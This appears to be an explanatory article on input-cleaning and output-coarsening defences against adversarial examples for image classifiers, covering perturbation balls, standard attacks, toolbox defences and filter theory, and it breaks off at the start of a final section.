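# Cleaning the input or coarsening the output: pre- and post-processing defences against adversarial examples

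## What are adversarial examples, and what is a perturbation ball?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model classified correctly before someone changed it slightly to make the model get it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures that turns pixel values into a score for each possible label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images with changes too small for a person to see that still switched a network's answer. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some with different layers or training data.

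Researchers have proposed many defences since then. The most studied, adversarial training, alters the model itself by training it on adversarial examples. A pre-processing defence instead transforms the data before the model receives them, in training, in use or both. It may blur or compress an image, or add noise to it, to try to remove or mask the attacker's change. A post-processing defence rounds, hides or distorts the model's scores before anyone sees them, so that an attacker who probes the model learns less. To judge either kind, we need to state exactly what it should protect. In most of this research, that is a small region around each true example, called the perturbation ball.

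### Distance, budget and accuracy

Write x for a true example, y for its correct label and f for the classifier's predicted label, and suppose that f(x) = y. A point x′ is an adversarial example at radius r if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and f(x′) ≠ y.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give essentially this definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but note that papers differ on whether the model must classify x itself correctly. The perturbation ball is the set of all points within r of x. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted label changes, so a ball is safe when the boundary lies outside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the same idea using a local robust radius, which is roughly the distance from x to the nearest point the model labels incorrectly. The model is robust at x for radius r if the local robust radius exceeds r.

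The shape of the ball depends on the measure of distance. L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its ball is round. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, and its ball is a cube. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Since a colour value has 256 levels, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses both budgets, and uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

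Neither CIFAR-10 region contains the other. The corners of the cube lie at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the centre, well outside the round ball. An L2 attacker can change a single colour value by the full 0.5, nearly sixteen times what the cube allows. Robustness in one region therefore does not guarantee robustness in the other. For both regions, Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout.

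Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may move each example anywhere within its ball, so one misclassified point in the ball counts as a failure. Nobody can check every point, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run attacks and count the examples that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every error found is real but the attacks may miss others. A lower bound requires a proof that no error exists within some radius. One way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

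In 2026 the gap between clean and robust accuracy remains wide. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best undefended model reached 99.5% clean accuracy.

These figures leave out many pre-processing defences, however, because Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients (as happens when a defence rounds its inputs), use randomness, or run an optimisation loop for each input. They exclude them because such features often hamper the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Anyone testing the excluded defences has to design an attack for each one.

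### How an attacker searches the ball

Training a network adjusts its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To choose the adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each input value, which can be computed with the same procedure that training uses.

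The simplest version takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its slope. They argued that this works because many small effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, an ε of 8/255 raises the output by about 96m, although no single value moves by more than eight levels.

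*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the stronger, many-step version, known as projected gradient descent, standard. The attacker starts from a random point in the ball, computes the gradient there and takes a small step uphill. If the step leaves the ball, the attacker moves back to the nearest point inside it, then repeats the process. For the cube, the step is a fixed amount times the sign of each slope, and projecting back means clipping each value to within r of where it began. For the round ball, the step follows the gradient itself, and projecting back means shrinking the total change to length r. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) treats these as standard results. The attacker can also restart from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

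On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels and used steps of 2. They trained a network against seven-step attacks, then tested it with twenty-step attacks, which reduced its accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Two variants of the method are now part of AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks used to produce the leaderboard's figures.

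The search for adversarial examples depends on a usable slope. A defence can stall the search by making the slope flat, jagged or random, which is called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues point out that this can defeat an optimisation-based attack without shrinking the set of adversarial perturbations.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A score-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the returned scores, but that is enough to estimate a gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The attacker tracks the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, nudges the image by a small amount μ in a random direction u, and records how much the gap changes. Averaging (change in gap ÷ μ) × u over many random directions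 gives an estimate of the gap's gradient. The attacker then moves the image in the direction that shrinks the gap and projects it back into the ball as before. A cruder attack doesn't estimate the gradient and instead tries random nudges, keeping each one only if it shrinks the gap.

A label-only attacker sees only the predicted label and has to estimate the decision boundary from the points where that label changes. This often takes more queries.

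A transfer attacker can prepare an attack without querying the target model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes a version in which the attacker trains a substitute model on separate data of similar size and quality, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and submits the results to the real model. How well this works depends heavily on the substitute. Under seven-step attacks, Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network when the attacker had the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the attacker used a copy trained only on ordinary images. The last figure is barely below the network's accuracy on clean images, so running only that test would have made the network seem much more robust than it was.

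In principle, a white-box attacker can do anything that attackers with less access to the model can. So if a defended model holds up better against a white-box attack than against a black-box one, the white-box attack was probably badly chosen, and often gradient masking has stalled it.

The separate term "adaptive" describes an attack designed with the defence in mind. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence's evaluation should assume such attacks, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the method is public and only small, replaceable secrets such as freshly drawn random numbers stay hidden. They consider tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query.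 It adds that a defence is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. That standard is right for asking whether a ball contains errors, but harsh for a service that can count queries and cut a user off. For such a service, the effort an attack takes matters in its own right, and defences that alter the output mostly aim to increase it.

### A random direction or the worst point

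The phrase "spherical perturbation" can refer to two different tests. In one, the tester picks a direction at random, moves a distance r along it to a point on the sphere, and asks how often the label changes. In the other, the tester asks whether any point in the whole ball has the wrong label. The first measures an average and the second a worst case, and robust accuracy concerns the second. (The spheres in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) are a separate matter, since there the data themselves lie on spheres.)

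In high dimensions the two answers can differ greatly. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, lies at an L2 distance of 0.1 from a decision boundary that is flat nearby. An attacker who steps straight towards the boundary needs a step of 0.1. A random step spreads its length over all 3,072 dimensions, so the fraction along any one direction is typically 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. A random step of length 0.5 therefore typically moves the image only about 0.5 × 0.018 ≈ 0.009 towards the boundary or, just as often, away from it. To cross, the step would need a fraction of 0.2 towards the boundary, eleven times the typical value. A lemma used in the proofs of *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) puts the chance of that below 4 in 10²⁶, so for practical purposes a random step five times as long as the attacker's will never cross the boundary.

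In general, they showed, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of dimensions. Here that means a length of about 5.5. They proved this for flat boundaries and, with looser constants, for gently curved ones. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives similar relations for other kinds of noise.

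Fawzi and colleagues also studied the case between the two extremes, where the attacker may search only a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then drops to √(d/m), so an attacker who controls just 1% of the dimensions brings it down to ten and still does far better than chance. On four image networks, with subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions, the measured distances averaged within about 10% of the prediction.

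The cube behaves in the same way. If all the weights in the linear model above have magnitude m, matching the sign of every change to the sign of its weight shifts the output by 96m, while choosing each sign at random typically shifts it by about 1.7m.

Even a model whose boundary runs very close to its data can thus be expected to withstand random noise, so success against noise proves little about attackers. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25 per pixel. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another, whereas training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%. They argue that zero-mean noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so it rarely produces a hard case for the network.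 Carlini and colleagues note that random testing can miss rare failures in general. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

Noise tests are informative when the noise is much longer than the radius of interest. If the noise is no longer than the ball's radius, a lack of errors is almost no evidence that the ball is free of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that, for a flat boundary, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest error. A 1% error rate at a standard deviation of 0.1 per value puts that error about 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of that strength has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

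### Is the ball the right thing to protect?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), raised what has become the standard objection, that real attackers need not stay in a small ball. For example, someone hiding malware from a detector, a case Carlini and colleagues discuss, has no reason to keep the file close to any original, as long as the program still does its damage and the detector passes it. Robustness at 8/255 would not stop an attacker who can rotate the picture, repaint the object or submit a different file.

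*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors detect almost all the images that AutoAttack produces. But AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, as an attacker who knew of one would, so the high detection rates are due more to the choice of attack than to the size of the ball.

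Researchers usually reply to Gilmer and colleagues by conceding the point and treating the ball as a minimal test. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", but think it almost certain that a model which fails inside the ball will also fail against more realistic attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise describe robustness in the ball as necessary but not sufficient. They add that the ball has an exact edge, so researchers can compare defences and measure progress, which is much harder when nobody can say which inputs count as attacks. They also say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

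The reply is sound when a realistic attacker can make every change the ball permits, as someone uploading an image file can. It is weaker when the attacker must print a sticker and rely on a camera to capture it, because they cannot set each pixel value separately. Nearly all defences that clean inputs or coarsen outputs concern software that accepts digital inputs, so an attacker can submit any input in the ball that the defended system still gets wrong.

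## Where can a defence change the data, and where the output?

Write a defended system as

P(f(T(x))).

Here x is the submitted input, and T transforms it before it reaches the model f. The output of f is now the full list of scores rather than only the predicted label, and P transforms those scores before anyone sees them. In an undefended system, T and P change nothing.

The formula describes a system in use. A defence can also act earlier by changing the data the model learns from, which changes f by giving the model different weights. The running system may then contain no T or P. A defence can therefore act in five places: on training inputs, on training labels, on inputs during use, on inputs during both training and use, and on outputs.

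Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by stage in a system's life and consider what the defender controls at each stage. Before training, the defender controls the data and the architecture. Once the model is in use, they write, the defender "only has control of the input samples". A defence that rounds scores has no obvious place in this scheme, although whoever runs a service also controls its replies. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, distinguish defences that change the training process, defences that change the model's internal structure, and external modules attached to a finished model. They then divide the modules into pre-processing and post-processing, as the formula does.

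### Pre-processors and their two switches

The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* is an open-source Python library of attacks and defences that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. The foundation lists 29 defence modules of five kinds: pre-processors, post-processors, trainers (for methods such as adversarial training), transformers (which modify a trained model) and detectors (which flag suspicious inputs).

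Every pre-processor in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* module has one switch for training and another for prediction. The table gives the default settings of both switches for the main image pre-processors.

| Acts by default in | Pre-processor | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Gaussian augmentation | Adds noisy copies of the images to the training set |
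| Training | Cutout | Blanks out a box in each image |
| Training | Mixup and CutMix | Combine training images and mix their labels to match |
| Training | Label smoothing | Makes the training labels less certain |
| Use | Feature squeezing | Reduces the number of colour levels |
| Use | Spatial smoothing | Replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood |
| Use | Total variation minimisation | Keeps a random set of pixels and rebuilds a simple image from them |
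| Use | PixelDefend | Moves the image towards likely ones with a generative model |
| Both | JPEG compression | Discards fine detail |
| Both | Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones that marks its level |

A user can change most of these settings, and the defaults have changed over time. The early version described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) applied feature squeezing during both training and use, whereas the current default is use only. A filter applied only during use can be placed in front of an existing model, but the model then receives images unlike those it learned from. Filtering the training images as well removes this mismatch but requires retraining the model.

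Thermometer encoding must be applied both in training and in use. With the default ten levels, it turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 30,720, which a model trained on ordinary images cannot accept. Gaussian noise can be added at either stage. The toolbox's noise module normally enlarges the training set with noisy examples, but changing one setting turns it into a different defence that adds noise to inputs in use.

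Most of the entries carry a reminder that defences have limitations, with a link to the evaluation guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

### Five ways to alter the output

By default, all five post-processors in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.postprocessor* module act only on predictions.

- Rounding keeps three decimals by default, so the user sees 0.621, 0.241 and 0.138.
- The class-label post-processor hides the scores and reports only that the first class won.
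- The confidence cutoff returns only scores of at least 0.25, which here means 0.6213 alone.
- The noise post-processor adds a random amount to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- The reversed sigmoid lowers high scores and raises low ones according to a fixed formula.

The formula for the reversed sigmoid replaces each score y with

y − β(s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here s is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The constant β sets the size of the distortion and γ its shape. With the toolbox's defaults (β = 1 and γ = 0.1) and two classes, a true score of 0.9 comes out as 0.845 and a true score of 0.999 as 0.833. The more certain answer therefore looks slightly less certain, and an observer cannot simply run the formula backwards, because two different true scores can produce the same reported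 one.

When the toolbox computes gradients for an attack, it includes the pre-processor T but leaves out the post-processor P. It estimates T's effect where necessary, by default treating T as if it returned its input unchanged. Leaving out P makes sense for a white-box attacker, who can read the scores before P changes them, so post-processing can hinder only an attacker who has to query the finished system.

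### Methods first meant for thieves and snoopers

Several of the post-processors come from research on other attacks. IBM Research's toolbox also covers extraction (stealing a model by querying it) and inference (using a model to learn about its training data).

In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used the reversed sigmoid to protect a paid service from a thief who submits many inputs and trains a copy of the model on the replies. The defence distorts the scores to make them poor training data but leaves the top label unchanged. In their tests, it cut the copy's accuracy by at least 20% or forced the thief to make up to 64 times as many queries. They also tried adding uniform random noise to the scores, but on some datasets this made the protected model's own answers unreliable.

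Researchers had already suggested rounding a recognition model's scores to stop attackers from reconstructing faces when *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested rounding against model theft, along with returning only labels. For simple linear classifiers with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than with labels alone. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimals did not hinder the theft of neural networks, and even when the service rounded every score to 0 or 1, the copy usually reached over 80% accuracy.

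Returning only the label or coarser scores was also an early proposal for defending against membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tested several such measures on a model of shopping records with 100 classes. The attack was right 92% of the time when given the top three scores and 66% of the time when given only the label. A later defence, MemGuard, adds noise to the scores to fool the attacker's classifier, which makes the list of scores an adversarial example. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, MemGuard reduced one attack to random guessing, but a re-evaluation with different attacks found the defended models still vulnerable.

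These results don't establish how well the same methods work against adversarial examples. A thief has to copy the model's behaviour everywhere, and can learn something from almost any reply. Someone looking for an adversarial example only needs to know which small changes bring one image closer to the decision boundary. Rounding may therefore hinder one of them much more than the other. The two problems are still indirectly connected, because a stolen copy can serve as the substitute in a transfer attack, which Lee and colleagues give as one reason to prevent theft.

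*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, separates defences that perturb inputs from those that perturb outputs, a division similar to the one between T and P. It also describes a defence that flips some of the training labels to make the decision boundary harder to steal. Like label smoothing, this defence acts on training labels.

### Cases that blur the division

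Label smoothing is the hardest defence to place. A training label is normally a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With ten classes and the toolbox's default setting, smoothing changes the one to 0.9 and each zero to about 0.011. Training on these softer labels tends to make the model's scores less extreme in use, which resembles the effect of altering the output directly. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) therefore lists label smoothing as pre-processing of the output, with no step at prediction.

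Judged by where it acts, however, smoothing is a pre-processing defence. It changes the model's weights, so it can move the decision boundary, and an attacker who obtains the model cannot remove the smoothing as they could a rounding step.

Nicolae and colleagues motivate label smoothing by saying it might reduce the gradients an attacker could exploit, but a defence that did only this would mask gradients without making the boundary safer. Zantedeschi and colleagues tested label smoothing on handwritten digits, using adversarial examples made on a different network. The network with smoothed labels did worse than the undefended one against all five attacks. Its accuracy was 86.79% against one-step examples, compared with 94.46% for the undefended network, and 20.28% compared with 40.70% when the attack took a random step first. These were transferred attacks on one easy dataset, but the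 results give no reason to expect protection from smoothing alone.

Feature squeezing causes a different confusion, because it lowers precision and so sounds like a post-processor. Nicolae and colleagues define it, for colour values between 0 and 1 and a chosen number of bits b, as replacing each value x with

⌊x(2ᵇ − 1)⌋ / (2ᵇ − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With three bits, each colour value has eight possible levels instead of 256. The arithmetic is much like that of rounding a score, but it happens before the model makes its decision. Coarser colours give the model a different image, which it may label differently. Coarser scores only describe less exactly a decision it has already made.

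A confidence cutoff acts on the output, but it can still change the system's decision. In a ten-class model, the winning score can be barely above 0.1. If it is below the 0.25 cutoff, the system returns no class. An attacker then has to push a wrong label above 0.25 as well as above its rivals, which makes the attack slightly harder. The same rule leaves some harmless but ambiguous images without an answer, and the designer has to decide whether that counts as an error. If the service replaces the missing scores with zeros, all the classes will be tied when a program tries to pick the largest score.

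Randomised smoothing does not fit the simple form of the formula either, because it runs the model many times for each input. It adds noise at T and takes the vote at P, so an operator can build it around a model without access to the model's internals. Fu and colleagues nevertheless group it with changes to the model's internal computation.

### What happens to harmless inputs

A score-based attacker tries to shrink the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. Fu and colleagues use this gap to describe the main structural difference between the two kinds of defence. Pre-processing shows the attacker the true gap for a different input, T(x), while post-processing shows an altered gap for x itself.

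Pre-processing can change the prediction even on a clean input, because the model may label T(x) differently from x. A post-processor that preserves the top label never changes the prediction, so the defended system has exactly the same clean accuracy as the original model. For the same reason, it cannot correct the label of an adversarial example, whereas a pre-processor might.

This holds only if the post-processor preserves the label, though Fu and colleagues describe it as a property of post-processing in general. Reporting only the label preserves it by design. Rounding does too, except when it produces a tie, which the service can resolve by reporting the top label separately. Random noise can change the label, because at the toolbox's default strength two scores that are 0.3 apart will change places about one time in seven.

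The reversed sigmoid also needs a check. Lee and colleagues required the top class to stay on top, but the formula does not guarantee this for every choice of β and γ. Suppose five classes have scores of about 0.30, 0.29, 0.21, 0.20 and one in ten million. At the toolbox's default settings, the formula raises the top score to 0.321 and the smallest to 0.334 before rescaling, so the least likely class becomes the top class. Such cases may be rare, but a deployer who relies on unchanged labels should compare the top class before and after P and restore the original if it has changed.

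### Why deployers add a layer instead of retraining

A company that uses someone else's model may have neither its weights nor its training data, but it can still filter the model's inputs and round its output scores. Fu and colleagues call such defences "plug-and-play" and report that adjusting the scores adds negligible computation. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* also lists as an advantage that masking scores works directly on a trained model's output.

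Adversarial training requires much more of the developer, who has to generate attacks throughout training. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient calculations for each batch of images. According to Fu and colleagues, adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images and often generalises poorly to attacks that were not used in training.

However, only some pre-processors can be added to a finished model without further training. Gaussian augmentation and label smoothing act during training, so they can't help once the model is finished. PixelDefend leaves the classifier unchanged but needs a separate generative model trained on suitable images.

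*2. Input threats*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, also recommends obscuring confidence scores, because many attacks rely on detailed output. It lists this control alongside monitoring use and limiting the rate of queries, but makes an exception for attackers who can use the same model or a similar one. This exception matters a lot for a company that has built its service on a publicly downloadable model, since an attacker can download the model too and read its full scores.

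## Why should removing noise from the input help?

A digital photograph can vary in far more ways than a classifier needs. With 8 bits for each of three colour values, a pixel can have any of about 16.8 million colours, yet people recognise most objects in black-and-white pictures. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that this needlessly large input space gives an attacker many opportunities to find an adversarial example. If a filter turns many similar images into the same image before they reach the model, the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

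Goodfellow and colleagues made the related argument that if each input value is accurate only to a certain precision, a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every change is smaller than that. Classifiers do so anyway because many small changes add up. A filter is meant to make the system ignore such changes without altering the model. It has to be coarser than the image format, though, because an attacker with a budget of eight levels can change each value by eight times the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record.

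A perfect filter would have to merge some inputs by mapping them to the same output. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), a paper on filters for language model prompts, includes a result of this kind for discrete inputs. If a filter leaves every safe input unchanged and turns every unsafe input into a safe one, then each unsafe input gets the same output as the safe input it is turned into. The same argument applies to images, where the difficulty is to merge an altered image of a cat with the original and not with an image of a dog.

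### How the filters work

Colour-depth reduction rounds each colour value separately. It uses the feature-squeezing formula given earlier, except that Xu and colleagues round to the nearest level instead of always rounding down. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, used three bits per colour value, which leaves 512 possible colours. Xu and colleagues saw some loss in colour images below four bits, but handwritten digits looked almost the same with one bit.

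Smoothing filters adjust each pixel using other pixels. A mean filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. Suppose an attacker alters a flat grey area in a chequerboard pattern, adding 8 levels to one pixel and subtracting 8 from the next. In a 3-by-3 pixel window, five changes have one sign and four have the other, so the average change is less than one level. But if the attacker adds 8 levels everywhere, the mean filter removes none of the change.

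A median filter instead takes the middle value of the window. Xu and colleagues used a 2 by 2 window, which has no single middle value, so they took the larger of the middle two. For a window containing 10, 11, 12 and 200, the filter outputs 12 and discards the outlier. This makes it useful against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. But the chequerboard passes through a 3 by 3 median filter intact, because most of the changes in each window have the same sign as the change at its centre.

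Xu and colleagues also tried non-local smoothing, which averages a small patch with similar patches from a wider area. This preserves edges and cancels random noise that averages to zero. But an attacker's changes may not average to zero, because the attacker can alter similar patches in the same way.

A bilateral filter averages nearby pixels but gives little weight to those with very different colours, so it smooths surfaces without blurring edges. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters …*, write the new value of pixel p as

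(1/W) Σ I(q) · Gₛ(‖p − q‖) · Gᵣ(|I(p) − I(q)|).

Here I(q) is the value of a neighbouring pixel q, Gₛ is a bell curve that falls with distance in the image, Gᵣ is a bell curve that falls with difference in colour, and W makes the weights add up to one. The defence applies the filter repeatedly, up to 100 times when the model is in use.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, from a flat tone to fine ripples. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, which people notice less, so weak fine detail disappears. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined this effect on images altered to disrupt the training of image generators. The alterations clustered around two values, but after strong JPEG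 compression the remaining error looked like bell-shaped random noise, which is usually much less harmful than a carefully aimed change of the same size.

An attacker with a budget of eight levels can still get a chosen pattern through mild compression. Shaping the change in a block like one of the 64 patterns can shift that pattern's strength by at least 52. Guo and colleagues used quality 75 out of 100, where the largest rounding step for brightness in the standard table is 61, so a shift of 31 is enough to survive rounding. The attacker cannot do this for all 64 patterns at once, because they share the same budget. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a refinement called feature distillation, which chooses the rounding steps to remove as much of the perturbation as possible, then adjusts them to preserve what the network needs.

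Total-variation minimisation rebuilds the image from a sample of its pixels. Guo and colleagues drop each pixel value with probability one half and look for the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z).

The mask M is one for the kept values and zero elsewhere, so the first term measures how far z departs from the kept values. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ (0.03 in the experiments) sets the weight given to smoothness. For example, a row of ten pixels alternating between 8 levels above and 8 below a flat tone has nine jumps of 16, for a total variation of 144, while a single edge of 100 levels adds only 100. The method therefore tends to remove speckle while keeping strong edges.

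Image quilting rebuilds the input entirely from pieces of clean images. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean images and replaced each patch of a new image with a similar one from the collection, using either the nearest match or a random choice from the ten nearest. The attacker still influences which patches the filter selects. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), quilting lowers accuracy on clean images, while total-variation minimisation slows the system down because it solves a new optimisation problem for every input.

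A learned denoiser replaces these fixed rules with a neural network. Xu and colleagues describe one by Meng and Chen that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image and then rebuilds it at full size. The compressed form cannot hold every detail, so the network learns to keep what ordinary images have in common. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes learned compression in similar terms and notes that it preserves more visual quality than JPEG at very small file sizes. Generative models go further and redraw the image. But a learned denoiser is itself a neural network, and Stalder and colleagues point out that attackers can fool it too.

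### When does shrinking distances help?

Suppose that, for every x′ near x, the filter T satisfies

‖T(x′) − T(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose also that the model f labels T(x) correctly and gives the same label to every point within s of it. If the inequality holds for every x′ less than s/L from x, then each T(x′) lies less than s from T(x) and gets the same label. The defended system is therefore safe to a radius of at least s/L. For example, if a filter halves all distances around x (L = 1/2), the defended radius is at least twice the model's radius at T(x).

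The number L is a Lipschitz constant, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains as the worst-case gain on a change to the input. A closely related bound applies to the model itself. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) divides the model's margin (how far the right class is ahead) by a multiple of the model's Lipschitz constant to get a guaranteed radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits a bound of this type to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). The exact Lipschitz constant is easy to compute for a simple blur, but the 2025 paper notes that computing it for a neural network is NP-hard.

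A small L helps only if the filter shrinks an attacker's changes more than it shrinks the differences between classes. A filter that halves the contrast of every image, by moving each value halfway to mid-grey, has an L of ½, but it also halves the distance between every cat image and every dog image. If x was 0.1 from the decision boundary and the developer retrains the model on the faded images, T(x) will be about 0.05 from the new boundary. The defended radius is then 0.05/½, or 0.1, as before.

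Stalder and colleagues analyse an ideal filter that leaves every unaltered image as it is and shrinks any departure from the set of such images. To get a particular change through the filter, the attacker has to submit a larger one. If the filter multiplies small changes by at most 0.5, the submitted change must be at least twice as large. If the filter removes all change in some direction, an attack that depends on that direction fails at any size.

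Even this filter would return two nearby natural images unchanged, so it does nothing to stop an attacker who can reach an error by moving from one to the other. Stalder and colleagues show that it also fails when a thin region of misclassified inputs reaches very close to the original image, because a perturbed image can still be inside that region after the filter has pulled it back.

Real filters do not meet this ideal. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that all of them change clean images, and some also increase the distance between images. For example, a pixel with value 0.5 may lie between four black and four white neighbours, and a bilateral filter may give all nine positions the same spatial weight and weight colour differences by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an attacker makes the pixel slightly lighter, the white neighbours gain weight and the black ones lose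 it. A small change to the pixel then comes out about 2.4 times as large, so the colour weighting that preserves edges can also amplify an attack near them.

In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) proved that removing only noise can help. They assume that an image with N values is a combination of K patterns from a known set. The filter keeps only the K strongest patterns, so a clean image passes through unchanged. For a linear score with random weights, an L-infinity attacker who does not know about the filter has only about K/N of the usual effect. An attacker who does know about it may do somewhat better, by a factor that grows with powers of log N, as long as each pattern covers only a small area. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, keeping 2% of the patterns raised a linear classifier's accuracy against the informed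 attacker from 0.25% to 95.37%.

This filter does not shrink a change made entirely of the patterns it retains, so L is 1 in Euclidean distance. The gain comes from s, because the model receives only combinations of a few patterns, and only errors among those combinations matter.

The attack must also be too weak to change which patterns the filter keeps. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues guarantee this if the weakest retained pattern has a strength above 2εb, where ε is the L-infinity budget and b is the largest sum of absolute values in any pattern. For the patterns in a JPEG block, b is 8, so with a budget of eight levels the weakest retained pattern would need a strength above 128. Much of the fine detail in a photograph is far weaker than that, so the guarantee is easier to obtain for simple images such as digits.

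All these arguments assume that a designer can separate signal from noise. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews a theory that makes this doubtful. The theory attributes adversarial examples to features that help predict the label in ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. In the experiments the paper cites, removing these features from the training data reduced vulnerability but also accuracy. If the theory is right, a filter that removes the attacker's change also removes evidence that the model was using. That would help explain the loss of accuracy on clean images, which *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) describes as the biggest obstacle facing most defences of this type.

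### Rounding 256 levels to eight

A short calculation shows how much depends on the data. It is arithmetic for an idealised case, not a published measurement.

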